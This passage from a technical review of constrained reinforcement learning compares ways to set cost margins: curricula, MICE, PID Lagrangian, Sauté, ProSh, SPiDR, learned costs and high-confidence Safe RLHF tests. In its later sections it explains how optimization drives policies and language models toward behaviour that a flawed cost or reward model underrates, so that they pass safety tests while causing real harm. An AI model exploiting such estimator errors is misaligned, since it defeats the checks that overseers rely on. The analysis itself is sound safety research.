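Other researchers start with a loose limit and tighten it. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a strict limit can keep an agent from ever finding a good policy. In one example, an agent has to cross at least five river tiles to reach a goal and may step on at most five. Two standard algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, learned to stay where they started. When the limit began high and fell gradually to five, both learned to cross.

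Shperberg and colleagues call this a cost-limit curriculum and tested three fixed schedules. If the limit starts at 100 and ends at 25, halfway through training it is 62.5 with the linear schedule, 78 with the cosine schedule and 53 with the exponential schedule. On Safety Gym tasks, the final policies had significantly higher returns than policies trained under the strict limit throughout.

The curriculum allows more cost during training. For CPO with a linear schedule, Shperberg and colleagues prove that the total training cost is at most the number of episodes times the average of the first and last limits, plus the usual error terms for CPO. In the example, the average limit is 62.5 per episode instead of 25. Such a curriculum therefore makes sense only where violations during training do no harm, as in a simulator. The paper also gives an example where it might backfire, in which the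 agent is allowed to step on only one river tile. The paper does not cover the opposite case, where training under a limit tighter than the real one helps.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, also loosen the limit early in training, but only for some updates. Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, gives a policy update extra budget if it makes the agent less likely to repeat actions it took in states where it had already exceeded the cost limit, and tightens the limit if the update makes those actions more likely. The adjustment is proportional to α/(1 − α), which shrinks as α falls from nearly 1 towards 0 during training. This factor is 9 at α = 0.9 and 0.11 at α = 0.1.

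On a task where a drone flies in a circle, ESB-CPO's costs started close to those of an algorithm with no constraint, then fell to the limit. It earned more reward than most of the methods Xu and colleagues compared it with. In a separate comparison on two tasks, its costs were slightly higher than plain CPO's. Its final costs were at or very close to the limit, which leaves no room for error if the critic underestimates costs.

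Pan and colleagues combine a loose start with a back-off. They begin training with a negative back-off of −500 on the nitrate constraint, which allows concentrations up to 1,300 instead of 800, and shrink it towards zero. After training, they search for the positive back-off that meets the violation target. A cost-limit curriculum could do something similar by ending below the budget, for example at 22 instead of 25, but the designer would still need measured violations to choose that value.

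## The case for correcting the cost estimate instead of the limit

Under a schedule that ends at 22 instead of 25, the policy still trains on a cost estimate that is too low. Supporters of the fourth position would correct the estimate and leave the limit at 25.

Gao and colleagues argue that the cost critic's error varies between states, so a single margin subtracted from the limit is too large in some states and too small in others. They expect the largest errors in dangerous states, because training pushes the cost estimate down hardest when the agent is over its limit.

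Suppose a critic's cost estimates are accurate on open ground but 6 too low near a hazard. A robot can take a detour with a true cost of 6, or a short cut past the hazard with a true cost of 10, which the critic estimates at 4. Lowering the limit leaves the short cut with the lower estimated cost. It also raises the penalty weight λ, which makes the robot prefer the short cut even more. Adding 6 to the estimate near the hazard raises the short cut's estimate to 10, above the detour's 6, without changing the estimates on open ground.

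It is unclear how unevenly the error is spread across states. Gao and colleagues point out that a new critic starts with more or less random predictions, which are likely to be too low wherever the true cost is high. But they plot the measured error against training time rather than each state's danger, so their plots show that estimates are too low but not whether the error is concentrated near hazards.

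### An extra cost near remembered hazards

Their algorithm is MICE, short for memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation. It keeps a memory of states in which the policy of the previous training round incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state s, MICE finds the 10 stored states m that are most similar to s and adds the cost

c_I(s) = √( Σ K(f(s), f(m)) ), where K(x, y) = ξ / (‖x − y‖² + ξ).

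The function f multiplies the state by a fixed random matrix, which shortens the state vector but roughly preserves distances between states. With ξ set to 0.001, if all ten neighbours coincide with the new state, each K is 1 and the extra cost is 3.16. The extra cost falls to 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and to 0.10 at a distance of 1. MICE then rescales these values to keep training stable.

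The cost critic learns from the observed cost plus β·c_I plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The factor β controls how much the memory counts. Let ε be the critic's estimate minus the true value, so that ε is negative when the estimate is too low. At the n-th update, with step size α, the rule is

β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − α·ε/c_I)).

If β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and c_I = 1, and we ignore γⁿ, an estimate that is 2 too low raises β to 0.7, and one that is 2 too high lowers it to 0.3. The extra cost therefore grows while the critic underestimates and shrinks once it overestimates. This should prevent the excess caution caused by a margin that only raises the estimate.

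### A margin that the algorithm sets itself

MICE comes in two versions, one built on CPO and one on PID Lagrangian. The CPO version requires the measured cost of the current policy, plus the predicted change in cost, plus the total discounted extra cost I, to stay within d. Moving I to the other side gives

J_C(π_k) + (predicted change in cost) ≤ d − I.

This is a back-off with b = I. As with fixed offsets, adding CPO's allowance for the size of the policy update bounds the next policy's true cost by d − I plus a step-size term. At Gao and colleagues' settings, that term is too large to guarantee a cost below 25, so the bound only shows whether I raises or lowers the limit.

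The size of I depends on where the policy goes. If 5% of steps pass near remembered hazards and each adds 0.1, then with γ = 0.99 the discounted total is 0.5, which is a fifth of a budget of 25 once that budget is discounted too. A policy that keeps away from the remembered hazards has almost no margin, which is what a designer would want if the memory covered every hazard. But a policy can also avoid the margin by moving to a hazard that isn't in the memory, which it couldn't do with a fixed offset.

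The factor γⁿ creates a second difficulty. Gao and colleagues need it to prove that the cost estimate converges to the true value, because the extra cost has to vanish eventually. It multiplies the correction as well as β. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.37 at the 100th update and 0.007 at the 500th. By then, an estimate that is 2 too low would raise β by only about 0.001. As the rule is written, the extra cost I fades to zero, and an underestimate that appears late in training gets almost no response. The margin is there early on, but the designer needs it for the final policy. The fading does no harm if the critic is accurate by the end of training, but the proof that it becomes accurate assumes a finite problem, a separate table entry for each state and action, and unlimited visits to all of them. None of these assumptions holds for a neural network on a robot.

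### What the experiments found

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In four, a point robot or a car either drives to goals among hazards or drives in circles without leaving a set area. In the other four, a robot runs in a straight line under a speed limit. They compared MICE with PID Lagrangian, the on-policy method CUP, and Sauté and Simmer, which both give the agent its remaining budget. They trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds.

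During training, MICE exceeded the cost limit much less often than the other methods, with similar or higher return. It never exceeded the limit on the speed-limited tasks. Sauté and Simmer were about as safe on those tasks but had lower returns. On two harder button-pressing tasks, MICE was safer than CPO at a comparable return.

The critic's error also approached zero, while the rival methods' critics still underestimated cost. This is the most direct support for the fourth position, since an unbiased critic needs no margin for bias. Gao and colleagues tested a simpler correction on two goal-seeking tasks, training two cost critics and using the higher prediction. This reduced the underestimate but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining error to the similarity of the two networks, which learn slowly and so make related mistakes.

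The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final costs, so it is hard to tell how much of the budget MICE leaves unused. It is also unclear which part of MICE is responsible for the results. Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with constants, varied the number of neighbours and removed the random matrix, but they did not test the memory with β held fixed. The correction of β against real costs may therefore matter more than the memory.

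### What the correction needs

The rule for β uses the true cost value, which is unknown, so MICE substitutes the discounted cost that the current policy incurs in newly sampled episodes. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on those samples. A deployed system that can't keep gathering episodes, or an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, can't use the correction in this form.

MICE also depends on correct cost labels. It stores a state in memory if the state's cost is above zero, and the simulators provide that cost without noise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labels may be noisy, and suggest storing states whose expected cumulative cost exceeds a threshold instead. That would reduce the effect of single bad labels. But if the critic supplied the expected cost and underestimated it, the memory would leave out the states it is meant to store.

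The agent also has to incur a cost before it can store it in memory. For domains such as driving, where unsafe samples are too dangerous to collect, Gao and colleagues propose filling the memory from existing data and reweighting that data to fit the current policy, but they did not test this.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies another form of local penalty, a network that gives each state its own multiplier, and identifies two weaknesses. The network can penalize safe states because they lie near hazards, and it can forget valid penalties as the policy moves elsewhere. MICE may share both. Its extra cost depends only on distance, so it also applies to a safe corridor beside a hazard. Its memory comes from the previous policy, so once the agent has avoided a hazard for a while, few stored states may remain near it.

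### Setting the multiplier from measured cost

An algorithm that already has fresh episode costs can use them directly and leave the critic out of the λ update. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel do this in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. After each batch of episodes, let e be the measured cost minus the limit, S the running sum of e (never below zero), and r the rise in cost since the previous batch (zero if cost fell). The multiplier is

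λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·S + K_D·r),

where the three K values are gains that the designer chooses. Suppose the limit is 25, K_P is 0.25, K_I is 0.01 and K_D is zero. A first measured cost of 35 gives λ = 2.6. If the next batch costs 25, λ falls to 0.1. The plain multiplier rule has only the S term and gives 0.1 both times, so it reacts weakly to the violation.

The S term removes the need for a margin against critic bias. Without it, λ would be positive only while the cost was above the limit, so if the task needed a λ of 0.5, a K_P of 0.25 would leave the cost permanently 2 above the limit. With the S term, λ keeps changing until the measured cost equals the limit, whatever the critic predicts. The measured cost is the undiscounted total for the episode, so the designer doesn't have to convert the budget to the critic's scale.

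On four Safety Gym tasks with four runs per setting, adding the K_P term reduced total violations during training for every K_I below 0.1. A large K_I on its own also stopped the swings in cost, but it made λ jump between extremes and lowered the return. The K_D term prevented cost from overshooting the limit.

Later papers found the gains harder to set. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied K_D on a task where a car pushes a box. Lowering K_D from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to 99.8% and the average cost from 35 to 121. On a button-pressing task, the violation rate was at least 99.8% at all three gains tested. With several constraints at once, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept costs reasonably steady near their limits. Both papers propose rival methods, so there was little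 incentive to search hard for good gains. Still, a designer who drops the back-off has to tune three gains instead, and they are not in units of cost.

The measurements are also noisy. Given the spread of episode costs that Liu and colleagues measured for a point robot, an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 5.5. With K_P = 1, that noise alone would move λ by about 5.5 from one batch to the next, which is why Stooke and colleagues smooth the K_P and K_D terms.

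This kind of feedback acts only after the agent has exceeded the limit, and it controls the average cost, not the cost of each episode. In Gao and colleagues' tests, PID Lagrangian exceeded the limit on at least one of the speed-limited robots. The second version of MICE combines the two ideas by using the measured cost plus the predicted change, including the extra cost near hazards, as the input to the PID formula.

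### Giving the agent its remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do without a cost critic and a multiplier. They add one number z to the state, the budget that remains. It starts at d and changes after each step to

z ← (z − c)/γ_c,

where c is the cost of the step and γ_c is the discount on cost. Dividing by γ_c expresses what is left in the units of the next step. In their experiments γ_c is 1, so z is simply d minus the costs so far. While z is zero or more, the agent earns its normal reward. Once z is negative, it gets a fixed penalty n at every step instead. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified task.

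Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within budget in every episode, provided that some policy can. This is stricter than limiting the average cost, and the difference matters even without randomness. On a double pendulum, two standard methods met the average limit only because low costs from some starting positions offset high costs from others.

The cost shortfall u disappears because z is a running count, not a prediction. But the reward critic now has to predict whether a plan will exhaust the budget, and because reward critics tend to be too optimistic, it tends to underestimate the chance of the penalty. The penalty is also finite in practice. Raising its size n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and more increased it again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical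 problems.

The approach worked well on small tasks. On a pendulum, none of the test episodes exceeded the budget, although 100 safe episodes are compatible with a violation rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. On Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues also say that the method does not address violations during training, which Simmer's schedule of limits is meant to reduce.

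A per-episode budget can reduce reward unnecessarily when the limit applies only to average cost. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5. The best policy takes a risky action half the time, for an average cost of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.5. Sauté would rule out that action because any episode that includes it costs more than 0.5.

The ProSh algorithm tracks a budget for expected cost. The agent proposes a mix of actions and assigns each one a share of risk. A separate critic estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action. If the mix needs more than the remaining budget, a shield blends in the safest known action. Ignoring discounting, suppose the remaining budget is 10, the proposed mix needs 14 and the safest action needs 6. The shield then plays the safest action half the time and the proposed mix the other half, which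 brings the average to 10.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the true expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99 the second term is 200Δ. To keep it below a tenth of a budget of 25, which is about 0.25 on the discounted scale, Δ would have to stay under 0.00125. Nobody can check that on a robot with continuous states, and a single badly estimated state is enough to break it.

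ProSh still uses a back-off, starting each episode with a budget of d − δ, where the designer sets the margin δ by hand. To guarantee safety, δ would have to be at least 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is the condition u ≤ b with a worst-case error in place of the shortfall. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give no rule for choosing δ, and they leave a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy to future work. Their critic may also tend to underestimate costs, because its learning target blends the lower of two predictions with their average.

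The ProSh experiments cover six tasks with three seeds each. ProSh stayed under the limit throughout on two tasks with speed-limited robots, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. On the two goal-seeking tasks, its average cost was below the limit, but some runs went over. It also got a lower return there than the on-policy methods CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit. The proof that ProSh can reach the best possible return covers only environments without randomness.

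*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) also addresses the problem of randomness, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Its agent may take an action only if the lowest achievable cost afterward fits the remaining budget. Suppose the remaining budget is 10, and an action costs nothing now but is equally likely to lead to a state where the lowest achievable cost is 4 or one where it is 14. The average is 9, so the agent may take the action. If the agent only subtracted costs from its budget as it incurred them, it would still have 10 left on reaching the second state, where no action fits.

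Brahmanage and Kumar instead reset the budget to the lowest cost achievable from the new state plus the slack the action left. In the example the slack is 1, so the budget becomes 5 or 15. It still averages 10, and the agent always has an allowed action. They prove that every policy that follows this rule meets the limit on average. A single episode can still cost more than d, which Sauté would forbid.

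The proof assumes that the agent knows the true lowest costs. In practice, the agent learns them from the dataset, using a regression designed to fit the low end of the predictions. Noise in the predictions would therefore tend to make the learned minimum too low, and the agent would allow actions that it should reject. Unlike the bound for ProSh, the theorem has no term for this error, and without new episodes there are no measured costs to check the estimates against.

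The average cost was nevertheless below the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. It was 57% of the limit over 21 Safety Gym tasks, 67% over eight tasks in a second simulator and 81% over nine driving tasks, so the method left much of the budget unused even without a hand-set margin. Brahmanage and Kumar note that their rule may be stricter than the original constraint in random environments, which could explain part of the gap. Each average also pools three seeds and three limits, so it can be below 100% even if a policy exceeded the tightest limit. On a task where a simulated car runs under a speed limit, for instance, the average was 98% of the limit with a standard deviation of 72%.

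## Whether disagreement and simulated tests detect the real cost error

A margin is large enough if it covers u, the amount by which the estimated cost falls short of the real cost, but designers cannot observe u during training. A disagreement margin is instead based on the spread of the critics' predictions, and a tuned limit is based on the violation rate in simulated runs. Either the spread or the violation rate can be near zero while the real cost is far above the estimate.

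### Errors that all the critics share

Disagreement measures the spread of the critics' predictions, so it misses any error they all share. If all five predictions in the earlier example were 6 lower, their standard deviation would still be 2.14 and the margin would not change, but the shortfall would be 6 larger. Adding critics doesn't remove a shared error, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them.

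Rare costs easily produce such a shared error. Suppose a car crashes once in 300 episodes and each crash costs 10. Its average cost is 0.033 per episode, more than three times the limit of 0.01 that Li and colleagues set for their simulated cars. After 200 episodes, there is a 51% chance that the replay buffer contains no crashes. If so, every critic learns from targets that contain no cost, and all their cost estimates move towards zero. Giving each critic its own random resample of the data would not help, because the resamples would contain no crashes either.

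Critics can also make the same mistake if they learn from the same target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that ensemble uncertainty estimates depend on the members being independent. For example, suppose each of five critics adds a fresh, independent error with standard deviation 1 at every update, with γ = 0.99. If each critic bootstraps from its own predictions, the errors accumulate separately and the spread between critics reaches about 7.1. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 3.2, so a margin of k = 0.5 times the spread roughly covers it. If all five bootstrap from their shared average, that average is just as inaccurate, but the critics differ only by their latest errors, so the spread is about 1. The same k then gives a margin of about 0.5, less than a third of the error's standard deviation.

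Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL, avoids this second problem by giving each critic its own target, but the critics still share a dataset and a policy.

### Comparing disagreement with measured error

In one of the few direct comparisons, Wu and colleagues plotted the critics' disagreement beside the gap between the upper confidence bound and the true cost. On Hopper, the two shrank together, as they should with a good margin. On PointButton2, where costs are sparse, the bound did not overestimate the cost early in training, so the margin was too small when the agent had the least experience of the hazards.

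The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks. More data makes critics both more accurate and more alike, so both curves would fall during training even if disagreement were a poor guide to error. A stricter test would check whether, at a single point in training, the critics disagree most in the states where they are most wrong. Wu and colleagues also infer from falling uncertainty that the predictions approach the true cost and that their spread approaches zero. The second result follows from the first but does not establish it, because critics can agree on a wrong value.

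Kwon and colleagues ran a different check on the ensemble behind their shield for in-context agents. If a cost prediction is an upper bound, it should be at least as large as the cost of the next step plus the discounted prediction for the following state. On trajectories from test tasks, they measured how often this held and the average size of the failures, both for the mean of their four critics and for the maximum, which the shield uses.

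| Task | Steps that pass, mean | Steps that pass, maximum | Average failure, mean | Average failure, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car robot | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| Two-legged runner | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Four-legged robot | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

Taking the maximum helped on three tasks and did slight harm on the other two. It can do harm because it raises both sides of the comparison. If the critics disagree more about the next state than about the current one, the maximum raises the requirement by more than it raises the prediction. Even with the maximum, between 10% and 30% of the steps failed. (The sizes of the failures are comparable only within a row, because each task has its own cost scale.)

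A critic can also pass this check without being accurate. The check compares the critic's prediction with one observed cost and the critic's own next prediction, so a critic that always predicts zero passes on every step that incurs no cost. Another weakness of the shield as a margin is that it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 on some tasks and 1.5 on others before comparing it with the maximum predicted cost. With 10 units left and a factor of 1.5, the shield does not change the weight of an action with a predicted cost of 15.

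Language-model research has produced similar evidence. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores responses as human raters would, and then train the language model to earn high scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models. Ensembles were harder to exploit than single reward models, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked because all the members made similar mistakes.

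Supporters of disagreement margins can respond to these problems by building better ensembles, with separate targets, different architectures and, where compute allows, separate pretraining. They can also measure the shortfall on a few test batches and set k to cover it. But the ratio of shortfall to disagreement can change. If the shortfall is 3 when the disagreement is 2, k must be at least 1.5. If the shortfall later falls to 1 and the disagreement to 0.2, k must be at least 5. A designer who measures the shortfall often enough to keep adjusting k could use the measurement itself as the margin.

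### What a simulated violation rate certifies

Tuning the limit to measured violations avoids the shared-error problem, because the violations are counted from the policy's behavior in test episodes, without using a critic. But these episodes nearly always come from a simulator, and a confidence bound such as Clopper and Pearson's applies only to the process that generated them.

A small error in the simulator can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a tuned policy holds the average nitrate level in a bioreactor 5% below its limit, and normal scatter between runs takes it over the limit in 1% of simulated runs. If the nitrate level in the real reactor is higher than the simulator predicts by 3% of the limit, the violation rate rises to about 18%. A million more simulated runs would estimate the 1% rate very precisely but would not detect this increase.

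Mowbray and colleagues criticize earlier back-off methods for ignoring this mismatch. They tuned their own policy on a Gaussian process model and, during training, subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was uncertain, to keep the policy in conditions that the data covered. The policy also met every constraint when tested on the equations that stood in for the real plant, and its average objective fell only from 15.29 on the model to 15.23 on those equations.

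The plant equations were an easy test because they also generated the 32 batches used to fit the model, so the only mismatch was fitting error. A real reactor could have a contaminant or a faulty sensor that neither the model nor the equations include. Mowbray and colleagues also warn that performance depends on specifying the starting conditions correctly, and that the policy will probably do worse if a batch starts outside the expected range.

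Results have been worse in harder tests. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to manage blood sugar in simulated patients with three types of diabetes and from three age groups. Policies that met their constraints in training often violated them on new patients. The algorithms included PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which measure the current policy's cost directly, but measuring cost on the training patients didn't protect the new ones. A shield that used learned models of the patients to filter out unsafe actions increased the time that blood sugar spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14% for these two algorithms.

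Testing on a wider range of simulated systems can still miss a bad case if violations are averaged over the range. A designer could vary the friction, mass or patient, and raise the back-off until violations are rare overall. If 5% of the simulated plants break a constraint in 20% of their runs and the rest never do, the overall violation rate is 1%, and the policy may pass. An operator with one of the bad plants would still see violations in 20% of runs. Certifying 99% satisfaction on each of 20 plants separately takes at least 9,180 runs without a violation, or 459 per plant, and still covers only those 20.

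### Margins for the gap between simulator and reality

Some recent methods try to estimate the simulator's error and add it to the cost. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts from domain randomization, the common practice of training a robot in many simulators with different physical parameters. In a constrained problem, domain randomization limits the average cost over the simulators. If a policy costs 20 on eight simulated floors out of ten and 45 on the two slippery ones, its average cost is 25, but it costs 45 on a real floor that resembles the slippery ones.

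They then bound the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · (average error in the predicted next state).

L is the largest rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state. The division by 1 − γ is there because a small error at each step affects all later steps. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average error of 0.01, the real cost could be 0.99 higher than the simulated one. That is 40% of a budget of 25 after the budget is converted to the critic's discounted scale.

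The next-state error is unknown before deployment, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At every step, it predicts the next state with several simulators that have different parameters, adds up the variances of their predictions, and adds a multiple of the total to the cost. Any constrained algorithm can then train on the higher cost. The extra cost acts as a back-off that grows when the policy enters situations where the simulators disagree. In one recording of a four-legged robot, the disagreement spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped.

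SPiDR kept two real robots within their safety constraints without any training on them, while plain domain randomization often failed to. This is the strongest result in favour of disagreement as a signal. SPiDR's disagreement comes from simulators in which an engineer varied physical properties that might differ in reality, whereas CAL's comes from the random initial weights of its critics.

The method is also limited to the variations on the engineer's list. If every simulator leaves out a loose cable, their predictions match and the margin there is zero. As and colleagues' guarantee requires a penalty at least as large as the worst simulator error, and they acknowledge that only data from the real system could establish that. The estimate works best when the real system is close to the simulated ones. If the penalty is too large, the robot may avoid places that are safe and rewarding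 but hard to simulate.

Another approach measures the prediction error after deployment. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with five physical parameters, including gravity and friction, between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested the robots with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. Most of the other algorithms became erratic, even though they received the true parameters as inputs. CPO and Sauté kept their costs low but lost much of the reward.

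The method's shield predicts where each candidate action will take the robot and subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to danger. The margin is proportional to a high percentile of the errors in recent predictions. With 99 recent errors and an allowed failure rate of 2%, for example, it uses the 98th smallest error. If the floor becomes slippery and the errors double, the margin doubles. Unlike disagreement, the margin responds to mistakes that all the models share, because it is based on comparing predictions with what happened.

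It responds only after the mistakes, though, and measures errors in the next state, not in total cost. The theoretical bound is also loose. If the shield always finds a safe action and the prediction errors stay within the margin 98% of the time, the robot may still incur a cost on 2% of steps, or 20 steps in a 1,000-step episode. The evidence comes from simulation with three seeds per method. The paper warns of "false confidence" when conditions go beyond what the training data covered.

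### When the cost function is wrong

So far this section has assumed that the cost function is correct and asked how well the cost can be estimated. If the function is misspecified, critic disagreement and simulated tests can both look perfect without detecting the error. For example, a warehouse robot's designer might assign a cost of 1 to each collision with a shelf and forget to include collisions with people. The critics see thousands of shelf collisions, learn to predict them and agree closely. In 1,000 test runs the robot never exceeds its cost budget, but in 50 of those runs it knocks someone over. Critic disagreement is near zero and the measured violation rate is zero because both are computed from the written cost, which leaves out the injuries.

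One remedy is to learn the cost from people's judgements. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) train a model on recordings of robots, each labelled only as safe or unsafe. The agent sees neither the true cost nor the budget. In the experiments, a script labelled each recording by checking whether its true cost exceeded the budget of 25, so the researchers could later compare each policy's true cost with that budget.

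Their simpler model estimates a cost ĉ for each step and a budget b̂, and puts the probability that a recording is safe at

σ(b̂ − Σĉ),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on existing recordings until it was about 95% accurate, and then used PPO-Lagrangian to train a policy against the learned cost. Their main model instead gives each step a score for how much it lowers the probability that the episode is safe, using a running summary of what has happened so far. The table gives the true costs on four of the twelve tasks, against the hidden budget of 25.

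| Task | Agent given the true cost | Simpler learned model | Main learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 29.1 | 284.2 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 2.1 | 99.7 | 22.4 |
| CarCircle2 (car driving in a circle) | 28.3 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| BallRun (rolling ball) | 17.8 | 35.3 | 24.7 |

With the simpler model, the policies exceeded the true budget on seven of the twelve tasks, and on Hopper by a factor of eleven, even though PPO-Lagrangian was enforcing the learned constraint throughout. Critics trained on the learned cost could have agreed perfectly, and a violation test based on the same model could have passed the policy. A model's 95% accuracy on existing recordings does not rule out errors on most of the behaviour that a new policy produces.

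One problem is that adding the same constant to the budget and to every episode's total cost leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so many combinations of budget and costs fit the labels equally well.

With the main model, the average cost was below 25 on all twelve tasks, while the agent with the true cost averaged above 25 on five. Some of this safety comes from a built-in margin. The constraint requires an average estimated probability of safety of at least 0.9, but Low and Kumar average the logarithms of the probabilities, which penalizes very low ones more heavily. If one episode in ten has an estimated probability of 0.01 and the rest are certain to be safe, the plain average is 0.901 and would pass. The average logarithm is −0.46, well below the required −0.105, which is the logarithm of 0.9.

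Because the policy's behaviour changes during training, they keep collecting labels and retrain the model on them. They ask for labels only where the model is uncertain, which worked about as well as labelling every recording. But more labels alone would not have fixed the simpler model, which received 6,000 labelled recordings on Hopper, compared with 2,993 for the main model. The selection rule also misses confident errors, as critic disagreement does, because it skips recordings the model is sure about. The labels came from a script that knows the true cost, so they contained none of the errors people would make.

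### High-confidence tests for language models

Training a language model usually involves a learned cost, because nobody can write down a formula for a harmful response. Safe RLHF (2023) trains one network to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness, both from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. It then maximizes helpfulness while limiting the average harmfulness score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a back-off and a final test, combining features of the disagreement and tuning positions.

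They first divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out set. During training, the language model must satisfy

average cost + K(δ) · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the tolerated harm and δ is the accepted probability of returning an unsafe model. This looks like CAL's formula, but the standard deviation is across responses and there is only one cost model. The basic choice of K(δ) is a value from Student's t distribution divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 2 and δ = 5%, the back-off is 0.10. They then widen it, because a model that has trained against the same prompts many times will look safer on them than it is.

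In the final test, the trained model answers each held-out prompt, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the tolerance, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the earlier model. The procedure provably returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, if there are enough prompts for the average to be roughly normally distributed. In experiments with three small language models, the procedure produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

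In that proof, "unsafe" means that the cost model's average score exceeds τ. No person rates the held-out answers. If the cost model scores answers 0.3 too low on average, a language model with a true average harm of 0.15 gets a score of −0.15 and passes with a tolerance of zero. More held-out prompts make this worse, since they shrink the back-off without changing the cost model's error. With 100,000 prompts, the back-off in the example falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

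A cost score of zero also may not mark the line between harmless and harmful responses, because the cost model learns only from differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 1 to every score would fit the comparisons just as well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF added training terms that pushed harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so a developer needs another way to decide which scores count as harmless.

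The test uses the average cost, so it can also miss a few very bad answers. Suppose 1% of answers have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of −0.2. The average is −0.098, and with 1,000 held-out prompts the upper bound is about −0.045, so the model passes.

A developer could address all three problems by having people rate some of the held-out answers. If raters judge 459 randomly chosen answers and find none harmful, the harmful share is at most 1% with 99% confidence, regardless of the cost model's scores. Ratings on the cost model's scale would also show its average error. If the difference between rating and score has a standard deviation of 1, the developer can estimate that error to within about 0.1 from 400 rated answers and add the estimate to the back-off. Both results depend on the raters' accuracy, and raters may miss medical advice that is confident but wrong.

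## Whether a margin holds when cost error grows under optimization

If a developer measures a cost model's error on one language model, adds that error to the back-off and trains again, the result is a different language model, on which the cost model has a different error. The same problem arises with robots. The shortfall u depends on the policy, and the training limit d − b affects which policy training produces, so changing b also changes the u that b has to cover. Longer training changes u too, because each update moves the policy towards behaviour that the estimate scores as low-cost.

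### How the required margin grows with the error

In this illustrative model with invented numbers, every policy in a large pool earns high reward. The policies' true costs follow a normal distribution with mean μ = 40 and standard deviation s = 10, so most exceed the budget of 25. Each policy's estimated cost is its true cost plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Training settles on a policy from this pool whose estimated cost equals the training limit.

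A low estimate comes partly from a low true cost and partly from a lucky error, in proportion to the two variances:

expected true cost = μ − (μ − estimate) · s²/(s² + σ²).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same formula for reward. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Shiqing Gao who led the work on MICE.) To find the margin, set the expected true cost to d and the estimate to d − b:

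μ − d = (μ − d + b) · s²/(s² + σ²), which gives b = (μ − d)σ²/s².

With σ = 5 the margin is 15 × 25/100 = 3.75. With σ = 10 it is 15, so doubling the error quadruples the margin. The table shows the expected true cost under four rules. All but the first are tuned to be exactly right at σ = 5.

| Back-off | True cost at σ = 5 | True cost at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Fixed at 3.75 | 25.0 | 30.6 |
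| Proportional to σ (0.75σ) | 25.0 | 28.75 |
| Proportional to σ² (0.15σ²) | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The proportional margin grows to 7.5 when the error doubles, which is half of what the policy needs.

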